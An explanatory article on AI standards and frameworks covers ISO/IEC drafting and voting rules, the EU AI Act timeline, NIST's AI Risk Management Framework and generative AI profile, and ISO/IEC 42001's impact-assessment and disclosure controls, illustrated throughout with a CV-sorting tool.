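# Standards for AI Impact Assessment and Public Disclosure

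## What AI standards are and who writes them

An AI standard is a published document, approved by a recognised body, that sets requirements or gives guidance for building, using or describing artificial intelligence. A standard may cover how a company manages AI in general, a single product such as software that ranks job applicants, or the reports a company writes about that product. Organisations use standards when they study how a system may affect people (an impact assessment) and when they decide what to tell regulators, customers and the public (disclosure). Many standards are still being drafted. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, reports that in July 2026 the main international committee had 44 published standards and 48 in development, while the European committee had 18 published and 35 in development.

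### Standards, frameworks, codes and laws

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish most international AI standards. Under Part 2 of their drafting rules, the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021), a standard must be based on consensus, approved by a recognised body and intended for "common and repeated use". Standards are voluntary, but a law or contract can make one compulsory by referring to it. For example, an employer that buys CV-sorting software may write a standard into the purchase terms, and the vendor must then comply with it.

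A framework is a structured set of recommended outcomes that each organisation adapts to itself, and no one can certify against it. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In EU law, a code of practice is a set of commitments that companies sign, without the national ballots that a standard has to pass. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission presents that code as a compliance tool comparable to a standard, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, it does not have the same legal effect.

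A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and a court or regulator can enforce it. ISO and IEC keep standards separate from law by forbidding drafters to put legal requirements into a standard. A document's title is a poor guide to what kind of document it is. For example, ISO/IEC 23053, on machine learning, is a standard even though its title includes the word "framework".

### "Shall" and "should"

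In an ISO or IEC document, the verb shows how binding a sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as an objectively verifiable criterion that an organisation has to meet without deviation to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable, without ruling out others. "May" gives permission and "can" describes a possibility. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature.

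A certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation or product meets stated requirements, which standards mark with the word "shall". An auditor can withhold a certificate if a company has skipped a "shall", but not if it has skipped a "should", which is a recommendation and leaves other options open. Companies can therefore be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which contains requirements for managing AI, but not to ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO (2025) describes as guidance for AI impact assessments. A company can truthfully say that it used ISO/IEC 42005, but that statement gives customers little to check.

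ISO and IEC allow only requirements that someone can check, and they rule out phrases like "sufficiently strong" as subjective. They also prefer requirements about performance to requirements about design. In their example, a standard for tables should set tests of stability and strength instead of demanding four wooden legs. Tables are easy to test, but there is often no agreed test for an AI system's fairness or its effect on society. Without one, a drafter will find it much easier to write "the organisation shall document its assessment" than "the system shall treat older applicants fairly". An auditor can confirm that the document exists, but its existence is weak evidence that the assessment was any good.

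### What a standard applies to

An AI standard can apply to an organisation, a system or a document. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's policies, roles, processes and reviews. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with assessing the robustness of neural networks (how well they keep working when inputs change). ISO/IEC 25870, still in development, will list the data elements that belong in an AI incident report.

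Confusing these objects leads to false confidence in AI systems. A vendor with a certified management system may still sell a CV-sorting tool that ranks people badly, because the auditor examined the vendor's processes, not the tool's rankings. A report can likewise be complete and accurate even when the system it describes is poor.

Four activities also need separate names, although in practice they feed one another:

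- **Risk management** is the continuing work of finding, weighing and treating what could go wrong, for the organisation or for others. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For the CV-sorting vendor, the list might include a lawsuit and a data leak as well as unfair rejections.
- **Impact assessment** is a documented study of how one system may affect individuals, groups and society, for good or ill. It starts from the applicants, and it covers benefits too, such as a faster answer.
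- **Testing** produces measurements. The vendor might run thousands of past applications through the tool and compare the results for men and women.
- **Disclosure** is giving information about the system to someone outside the organisation.

Doing one of risk management, impact assessment, testing or disclosure does not guarantee the others. For example, a vendor can publish a long statement about a system it has not tested. ISO and IEC address these activities in separate documents. ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk management, ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment, the draft ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing, and ISO/IEC 12792 covers the categories of information that make a system transparent.

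Disclosure varies further with the recipient, as the hiring example shows.

| Recipient | Why they need the information | What they might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | To check that the vendor obeys the law | A technical file with design choices and test records |
| Customer (the employer) | To use the tool properly and within its limits | Instructions with the intended purpose and known weaknesses |
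| Affected person (the applicant) | To understand a decision, and perhaps contest it | A notice that software ranked the application |
| Public | To compare companies and scrutinise them | A published summary or an entry in a register |

Much of a regulator's file may be confidential, and a notice that suits an applicant would have far too little detail for an engineer. The claim that a company "discloses its test results" therefore means little unless the reader knows who receives them.

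### The bodies

ISO and IEC run their information technology work through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its AI subcommittee is SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017. The members are countries, each represented by a national standards body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States and the British Standards Institution (BSI) for the United Kingdom. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* lists 35 participating and 65 observing national bodies for JTC 1 as a whole. ANSI also provides the secretariat of both JTC 1 and SC 42, and the rules require it to do so without favouring the United States. ANSI (2025) lists the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards as the administrator of the US advisory group to SC 42.

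Other organisations take part as liaisons. SC 42 has many, including the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. Category A liaisons, which participate most fully, can propose new standards and nominate experts, but only the national bodies vote on drafts.

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrical subjects, set up jointly in June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Danish national body holds the secretariat, and the committee adopts international standards where they fit and writes its own to support EU law. Experts apply to join through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

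Standards on impact assessment are meant to protect people who rarely sit on the technical committees that write them. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants in JTC 21 came from industry and defended this as natural for highly technical work. It counted more than 200 registered experts but had no official breakdown at the time, so the size of the majority is unclear. Outsiders also see little of the drafting. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential, although each European standard goes through a public enquiry before adoption. Finished standards usually cost money. ISO, for example, sells the 39-page ISO/IEC 42005 for 181 Swiss francs.

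The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that publishes its own standards outside this system of national members. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal, highlights its work on AI ethics. IEEE is also a liaison of SC 42.

NIST is a US government laboratory within the Department of Commerce. Unlike ISO, it has no national members and holds no international ballots. Its staff can contribute to ISO work through the US delegation, and NIST can issue a framework under its own name.

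### How ISO and IEC make a standard

When a national body proposes a standard on a new topic, the committee's participating members vote on the proposal, for 12 weeks by default under Part 1 of the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026). To pass, it needs a two-thirds majority of those voting. At least five of the members that voted yes must also nominate experts to do the work, or four if the committee has fewer than 17 participating members. A vote against counts only if the national body casting it gives a reason.

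The experts then form a working group and write a working draft. Those whom national bodies appoint act in a personal capacity, so they do not formally speak for their country, though this rule leaves open who pays for their time. Once the group agrees on a text, it goes out as a committee draft. National bodies normally have eight weeks to comment, and the committee has to respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus. (The chair can also skip this stage if the experts already agree.)

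ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. Objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto.

The enquiry draft then goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. For example, if 30 participating members vote 20 to 10 in favour and 10 other national bodies all vote in favour, the draft passes with exactly two thirds of the participating members' votes in favour and exactly a quarter of the 40 votes against. If one of the 10 other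 bodies voted against it instead, the draft would fail, with 11 negative votes out of 40.

A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it usually puts a final draft to a six-week vote under the same two conditions. After that vote, only obvious errors can be corrected. Publication follows within six weeks.

These voting and comment periods add up to only 38 weeks, so on a typical project most of the time goes into drafting and settling comments. *Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from the Norwegian national body Standard Norge, gives up to 36 months for the default path and as little as nine for the shortest, which goes directly from the proposal to the enquiry draft. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though they can extend the deadline once by up to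 a year. That is slow for AI, because a three-year project can outlast several generations of the models it was meant to cover. Other bodies vary the details, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds the same broad stages at ISO, BSI, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union.

A committee that cannot wait for a full standard, or cannot agree on one, can publish a lesser document. A Technical Specification ("TS" before the number) suits a subject still under development. It may contain requirements and needs a two-thirds majority in a single eight-week ballot. A Technical Report ("TR") needs only a simple majority but cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. In European numbering, "EN" marks an adopted standard and "prEN" a draft.

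### The EU AI Act in outline

Much of JTC 21's work supports the EU's AI Act of 2024, which assigns duties by role and by risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that builds a hiring tool for its own use is both. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems come next and carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The third level covers systems with mainly transparency duties, and the fourth covers everything else, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk because Annex III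 lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

The EU AI Act's duties start on different dates. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The general date of application was 2 August 2026, and a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026. The high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set those two dates in July 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. High-risk systems already on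 the market before the relevant date are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

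## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had directed. To write it, NIST issued a request for information, ran three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page in NIST's online resource centre. The framework is free to download.

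NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. The AI Act's definition is narrower because it covers only harm. NIST counts harm to people, organisations and the planet. The framework is meant for any sector and any use. It is voluntary and, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, offers no certification, although some US state laws reward companies that follow it.

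### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics. The last column of the table applies them to the CV-sorting tool.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A question about the CV-sorting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it keeps doing so without failure under given conditions | Do high-ranked applicants turn out to suit the job? |
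| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Usually a minor concern for this tool |
| Secure and resilient | The system resists unauthorised access and use, and recovers from unexpected events | Can an applicant hide text in a CV that raises its rank? |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcome | Do applicants know that software ranked them? |
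| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means in context | Can a recruiter see why a CV ranked low? |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system respects people's control over facts about themselves | Does the tool infer an illness from a gap in employment? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination | Do equally qualified men and women rank equally? |

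NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that fails at its job is not trustworthy however secure or private it is. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. Outsiders will struggle to find out whether a system is accurate or fair if it is not transparent, though transparency does not guarantee either.

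Improving one characteristic can worsen another. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy. The vendor might face this problem with disabled applicants if its records include so few of them that masking their details leaves too little data for a fairness test. According to NIST, measurement can reveal such a tradeoff, but resolving it depends on the values at stake. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgement.

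NIST also warns that removing harmful bias does not make a system fair. The vendor's rankings could be balanced between men and women even if blind applicants cannot use the application form.

### The four functions

The second half of the framework, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reproduces online, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, roles, training and culture. The other three usually apply to a particular system.

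Under Map, the CV-sorting vendor would establish what the tool is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. NIST expects the vendor to know enough by then to make an initial decision about whether to build the tool. Under Measure, the vendor would test the tool before release and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it would rank the risks it has found and respond to them, for example by reducing them, passing them to someone else, avoiding them or accepting them. As one of the Manage outcomes, it would also consider alternatives that do not use AI, such as having recruiters read every CV.

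The four functions divide into 19 categories, which divide further into 72 subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13.

The subcategories describe outcomes. MAP 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST does not use "shall" to make these outcomes binding, as an ISO standard would. It says they are not a checklist or necessarily a sequence of steps, and that some organisations may choose only some of them. It expects most users to set up Govern first, then start on Map, and return to each function as the system and its surroundings change.

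A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for reaching each outcome. NIST describes it in slides as "a more detailed how-to", but it is as voluntary as the framework, and users take from it what they need.

### Records for assessment and disclosure

NIST specifies the outcome but lets the organisation choose the form of the record, so the records below are examples of what the CV-sorting vendor could produce.

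MAP 5.1 is the part of the framework that comes closest to an impact assessment. The organisation documents the likelihood and size of each impact it has identified, good or bad. It can draw on the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the development team. A vendor of software that ranks job applicants might keep a register with one line per impact. If older applicants rank below equally qualified younger ones, the line for that impact would give its estimated likelihood, the trial results behind the estimate, and the consequence for the applicant, who loses an interview. NIST supplies no scale for likelihood or size, so one vendor could rate a finding "moderate" and another could rate the same finding "severe".

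Under MAP 5.2, the organisation assigns staff to consult "relevant AI actors" regularly and uses their feedback in its work. The record would be a consultation plan with named staff, plus a log of comments and the changes that followed. NIST's list of AI actors includes affected people, but the vendor can decide which actors are "relevant", so it could fill the log by talking only to the recruiters who buy the tool.

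Under MEASURE 2.8, an organisation examines and documents risks related to transparency and accountability. For example, a vendor of software that ranks job applicants might write a memo on what applicants cannot find out about their ranking, and on whether the vendor or the employer is responsible for a wrong ranking. The memo is enough to meet the outcome, and the vendor does not have to tell applicants anything.

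For MEASURE 2.9, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model and interprets its output in context. The vendor would need a technical description of the model with its test results, and a guide for recruiters. The guide might say that a score of 80 compares an applicant with others for the same post and does not mean an 80% chance of success in the job. (NIST has worked separately on drafts about documenting models and data.)

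GOVERN 4.2 is the subcategory most directly about disclosure. It calls for teams to document the risks and potential impacts of their AI and to "communicate about the impacts more broadly". It does not specify who should be told about the impacts, when, or in how much detail, so the communication could be a public summary of the risk register, a notice to customers or a talk to another department.

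Other subcategories would add these records:

| Subcategory | Outcome | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6 | The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems | A list of systems, each with a responsible manager |
| MAP 1.5 | It sets its risk tolerance | A signed statement of the error rates it will accept |
| MAP 2.2 | It documents what the system cannot do and how people oversee it | Instructions warning that no one has tested the tool on CVs in French |
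| MEASURE 1.1 | It chooses metrics and documents what it will not or cannot measure | A test plan with a list of gaps |
| MEASURE 1.3 | It involves experts who did not build the system | A reviewer's report |
| MEASURE 2.11 | It evaluates fairness and bias | Selection rates by sex and age |
| MEASURE 3.3 | It lets users and affected communities report problems and appeal | A complaints channel and a log of appeals |
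| MANAGE 1.1 | It decides whether to go ahead | A dated decision with reasons |
| MANAGE 1.4 | It documents the risks that remain for buyers and end users | A statement of remaining risks |
| MANAGE 4.3 | It tells relevant AI actors, including affected communities, about incidents and errors | A notice to employers and applicants |

An organisation that produced all of this would have most of the material for an impact assessment, though it might never share much of it externally. About half of the 72 subcategories call for documentation. Apart from those covering internal lines of communication, only GOVERN 4.2, GOVERN 4.3 and MANAGE 4.3 mention communicating or sharing information, and none of the 72 names the general public or a regulator as the recipient.

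### Profiles

A profile adapts the functions and subcategories to a particular setting. NIST gives a hiring profile as an example but does not prescribe a template. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then plan how to close the gaps. The CV-sorting vendor might find that it tests for bias once a year and aim to test before every release. Cross-sectoral profiles cover a technology or activity that many industries share.

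NIST released a profile of that kind for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, on 26 July 2024. It prepared *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) under an executive order of President Biden. The document sets out 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and NIST offers one way of grouping them:

- Technical failures include confabulation (false output that the system presents with confidence), harmful bias or homogenisation, dangerous, violent or hateful content, and components from suppliers that no one can trace.
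- Misuse covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, obscene or abusive content, damage to the integrity of information, and attacks on information security. NIST also places unhealthy relations between people and AI here, such as over-reliance.
- Effects on society include environmental impacts and infringement of intellectual property.

The twelfth risk, to data privacy, falls into all three groups.

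A language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, so its output can be fluent and wrong. NIST calls this confabulation, and its definition also covers output that departs from the material the user supplied. Suppose the vendor adds a feature that summarises each CV, and a summary leaves out an applicant's nursing degree. The applicant is harmed if a recruiter believes the summary and rejects them. NIST gives a similar medical example, in which a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

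The vendor would enter this risk in its MAP 5.1 register and estimate its likelihood by checking a sample of summaries against the original CVs. Under MEASURE 2.5, which concerns validity and reliability, it would test the feature before release. The profile lists suggested actions by subcategory over about 35 pages. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) highlights several, including protocols for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and a response team for harms that emerge later, such as a system that falls below minimum accuracy. Here the response team might switch off the summaries and have recruiters reconsider the applicants they had rejected. The vendor would still have to decide how many wrong summaries to accept.

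The profile covers only risks for which NIST saw evidence in 2024 and leaves out speculative ones. Most of its actions concern governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents, because the working group behind it concentrated on those subjects. Some of its evidence is also out of date. NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine, but that research tested the models of the time and doesn't show how much help those of late 2026 could give.

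A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note of about two pages, which contains no draft outcomes or actions that an operator could apply. Sheh and Stanley (2026) say in *Concept Note* that the profile will guide infrastructure operators towards suitable practices and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. Their examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, systems that monitor industrial plants, and autonomous robots with fail-safe controllers. The profile would address needs that matter less in an office, such as predictable behaviour and "graceful degradation", meaning that a damaged system loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. Sheh and Stanley ask operators for use cases, points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance, and NIST invites them to join a mailing list on its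 *Concept Note* page.

### The revision of version 1.0

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028 but began revising it earlier, on instructions from the White House. NIST reports in a note above the online copy of its *Executive Summary* (2023) that the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 required it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

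How much text NIST would remove depends on how broadly it interprets the instruction. None of the 72 subcategories contains the words "misinformation" or "climate". The clearest target is the category GOVERN 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". MAP 1.2 mentions demographic diversity, and MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training models. The generative AI profile contains more obvious candidates for removal, because it mentions misinformation campaigns and lists environmental impact as a separate risk, but the instruction, as NIST reports it, concerns version 1.0.

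Deleting GOVERN 3 could affect the quality of assessments as well as their vocabulary. NIST argued in 2023 that diverse teams share assumptions more openly, which helps them identify problems and new risks. A team in which everyone is under 35 may not think to test how the CV-sorting tool treats applicants of 60. A vendor could still use diverse teams after the deletion, but it could no longer cite the federal text as a reason.

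NIST's main page for the framework has also changed with the administration. In January 2025, it mentioned President Biden's executive order and a State Department profile on human rights (NIST, 2025). Neither appeared there in June 2026.

NIST has not published a version 2.0, so a contract that cites "AI RMF 2.0" refers to a document that does not exist. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* main page said that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August a banner on the resource centre still said that a revised version was in progress. Several websites report otherwise. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a finished version with new material on security. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* reports a draft dated 8 April 2026, with a section on AI agents and a table matching it to the EU AI Act. NIST's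 main page does not list this draft, and the only April release it mentions is the concept note on critical infrastructure, published on 7 April.

### "Super intelligence"

NIST's recent publications call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

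The legal definition did not change either. In the order, "super intelligence" includes whatever US law already defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, which only Congress can change.

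Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. In a US government document from October 2026 or later, the term can refer to the CV-sorting tool. NIST's AI centre now calls itself CAISSI, and in November it asked for comments on a draft it announced as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A NIST bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), retroactively applies the new term to a workshop held in May, four months before the order.

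The framework has kept its title. On 30 September, the day after the order, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page had its new heading, but its menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". Anyone searching NIST's work for guidance now needs both terms. Wiley Rein expects further trouble if federal vocabulary diverges from the international standards, state laws and company policies that still use "AI".

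### Thresholds and evidence

Critics mainly object that the framework sets no thresholds, so any organisation can claim to be aligned with it, and that nobody has shown that it lowers risk. The first point is correct. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk stays within its tolerance, but it sets that tolerance itself under MAP 1.5.

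The AI RMF sets no limit of its own on bias, so two vendors can get the same test result, act on it differently and both say that they follow the framework. Suppose each finds that its tool shortlists women at 80% of the rate for equally qualified men. One has decided to tolerate no gap above 5% and withdraws its tool, while the other has decided that 25% is acceptable and starts selling. Both have evaluated bias, documented the result and compared it with their tolerance. If a law forbids the gap, the second vendor is still breaking that law.

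NIST says that development and deployment should stop where a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring. It gives no test for "unacceptable" and has no power to enforce the advice. In a concept paper open for comment until January 2022, NIST proposed "Tiers" alongside the core and the profiles. NIST's cybersecurity framework uses tiers to describe how rigorous an organisation's practices are. Tiers might have made organisations easier to compare, but version 1.0 of the AI framework doesn't include them.

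NIST defends the framework as adaptable by design. When it released the first draft in 2022, it asked whether the text had the right level of specificity for different uses and was flexible enough to last as technology changed. A single error limit for tools that screen for cancer, rank CVs and recommend music would be too lax for some and pointless for others. NIST also tells organisations to follow the limits that laws, regulators and professions already set, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance only where none exist.

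Sector regulators can build on that division of labour. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, including a method for sorting systems into illustrative risk tiers. NIST still leaves the choice of tests to each organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

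Adaptability is a good reason for leaving out universal thresholds. It works less well where no law or regulator sets them, because the company that profits from the system then decides how much risk other people should bear. It also does not answer the objection about evidence. In 2023, NIST wrote that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work, including ways to measure real improvements in trustworthiness, and encouraged users to evaluate their own results in the meantime. The benefits NIST expected were mostly better processes, such as clearer documentation, explicit decisions on whether to proceed and more sharing of information, all of which an organisation could gain without harming fewer people.

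In June 2026, the framework's main page linked to the Playbook, a roadmap, crosswalks and examples of use, but to no evaluation of whether users' systems had become safer or fairer. The examples show that some organisations use the framework, but not how many or how thoroughly. A convincing study would compare harm from similar systems with and without the framework, and allow for the likelihood that careful companies are more willing to adopt it. Researchers would first have to establish what each company had done, because users can choose any of the 72 subcategories.

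A customer who reads that a vendor is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" can check the claim only if the vendor also states which subcategories it applied, what risk tolerance it set and what its tests found. An employer can ask for records of all three before buying a hiring tool, but the framework gives a rejected applicant no right to them.

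## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets them, which the NIST framework does not allow. The standard (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023) applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services containing AI. CEN approved the same text as a European standard in March 2026. European drafters have written a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, to support the AI Act.

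### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, use the same clause numbers and titles, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its existing audits and reviews to AI. The clauses roughly follow the plan-do-check-act cycle (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

| Stage | Clause | Main duties | What the CV-sorting vendor might do |
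|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4. Context | Identify the organisation's circumstances and the people with a stake in its AI, and set the scope of the management system | List employers, applicants and regulators |
| Plan | 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Put a named director in charge of AI risk |
| Plan | 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess risks and impacts, and set objectives | Decide how large a gap between men's and women's rankings it will accept |
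| Do | 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and records | Train the people who run the bias tests |
| Do | 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and treat the risks | Assess the ranking tool and fix what it finds |
| Check | 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and report to top management | Have another team check that the bias tests took place |
| Act | 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Find out why someone skipped a test, and change the release procedure |

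These duties concern the vendor's conduct, and the clauses set no minimum accuracy or fairness for the tool. The clauses often require an organisation to make a decision without specifying what to decide. For example, an organisation has to determine whether climate change is relevant to its management system, but can conclude that it isn't.

Top management's AI policy must include commitments to meet "applicable requirements" and to keep improving the management system. Staff must receive the policy. Outsiders need access to it only "as appropriate", so the vendor could show it to customers but not to applicants.

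### The Annex A controls and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A lists measures, called controls, that an organisation can use to treat its risks. ISO/IEC define a control as anything that maintains or changes a risk, and add that controls may not always have the intended effect. The usual count of 38 is correct. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the standard to a Singaporean testing framework, lists every control by number:

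| Group | Subject | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 | AI policies | 3 |
| A.3 | Roles and the reporting of concerns | 2 |
| A.4 | Resources, including data, tools and staff | 5 |
| A.5 | Assessing impacts | 4 |
| A.6 | The AI system's life cycle | 9 |
| A.7 | Data | 5 |
| A.8 | Information for interested parties | 4 |
| A.9 | Responsible use | 3 |
| A.10 | Suppliers and customers | 3 |

An organisation decides which of the 38 controls are necessary and records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. It can also add its own controls. The CV-sorting vendor might omit A.10.3, on suppliers, because it buys no data or models, and add a monthly review of rejected applications. Google Cloud tells customers on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

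Unlike the controls, clauses 4 to 10 are mandatory. Even if the vendor left out every control in A.5, clause 6.1.4 would still require it to assess the effects of its tool.

The statement of applicability shows which measures an auditor could expect to find. This makes it one of the most useful documents for a customer, but the standard does not require the organisation to publish it.

### Impact assessment in clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4

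Under clause 6.1.4, an organisation defines a process for assessing how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society. Davies notes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that the process covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, a vendor of CV-scoring software may intend recruiters to read the CVs as well as the scores. But it can foresee that a busy recruiter will instead reject everyone who scores below 60, so it also has to assess how that would affect those applicants.

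Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to carry out the impact assessment at planned intervals, which it chooses, and when it proposes a significant change. NIST has published a crosswalk that matches this clause to GOVERN 1.5, its outcome on periodic review, so a vendor that uses both the standard and NIST's framework could keep one schedule.

The controls in A.5 add some detail:

- **A.5.2** calls for an impact assessment process.
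- **A.5.3** calls for documentation of the results.
- **A.5.4** covers effects on individuals and groups. The vendor might examine whether the tool marks down applicants who took time off for an illness.
- **A.5.5** covers effects on society, which can be good or bad, as Aviso Consultancy's *Assessing societal impacts of AI systems* points out. If most large employers in a city bought the same tool, an applicant whom it underrates could lose every job there, not just one.

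Like NIST's framework, the standard has no severity scale, so an auditor would struggle to fault the vendor for judging an effect "minor". Davies finds that the standard gives little detail, and ISO and IEC have put most of their advice on method in a separate guidance document, ISO/IEC 42005.

### Disclosure in A.8

The four controls in A.8 are the main part of the standard on disclosure.

| Control | What the organisation does | What the vendor could produce |
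|---|---|---|
| A.8.2 System documentation and information for users | Works out what users need to know and provides it | A guide for recruiters with the tool's purpose and known weaknesses |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Gives interested parties a way to report harm | A web form for applicants |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Documents a plan for telling users about incidents | A procedure for emailing employers after a scoring error |
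| A.8.5 Information for interested parties | Determines and documents its obligations to report information about the system | A list of the reports that laws and contracts require |

The title of A.8.3, "External reporting," refers to reports that come in from outside, such as an applicant's complaint. The control does not require the vendor to report anything to the public.

The users in A.8.2 and A.8.4 are the vendor's customers, the recruiters. Applicants are affected by the tool but don't use it, so a vendor could follow its incident plan by telling recruiters about a scoring error without telling the applicants who were wrongly ranked. A.8.5 is broader because it covers all interested parties. But Aviso Consultancy's *Information for interested parties* describes the control as determining and documenting obligations, so the vendor's list of obligations can be short if no law or contract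 requires it to inform applicants.

The standard does not require an organisation to publish its impact assessment either. The organisation decides whether it is appropriate to share the results with interested parties. A company can therefore meet every requirement on impact assessment and disclosure without publishing anything about its system.

### Risk criteria and scope

Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to establish criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but the organisation sets them itself, as with NIST's risk tolerance. If the CV-sorting vendor accepts a 25% gap between the shortlisting rates of women and men, the auditor can check that the vendor wrote the limit down, tested against it and acted on the results, but the standard does not specify a smaller gap that the auditor could require.

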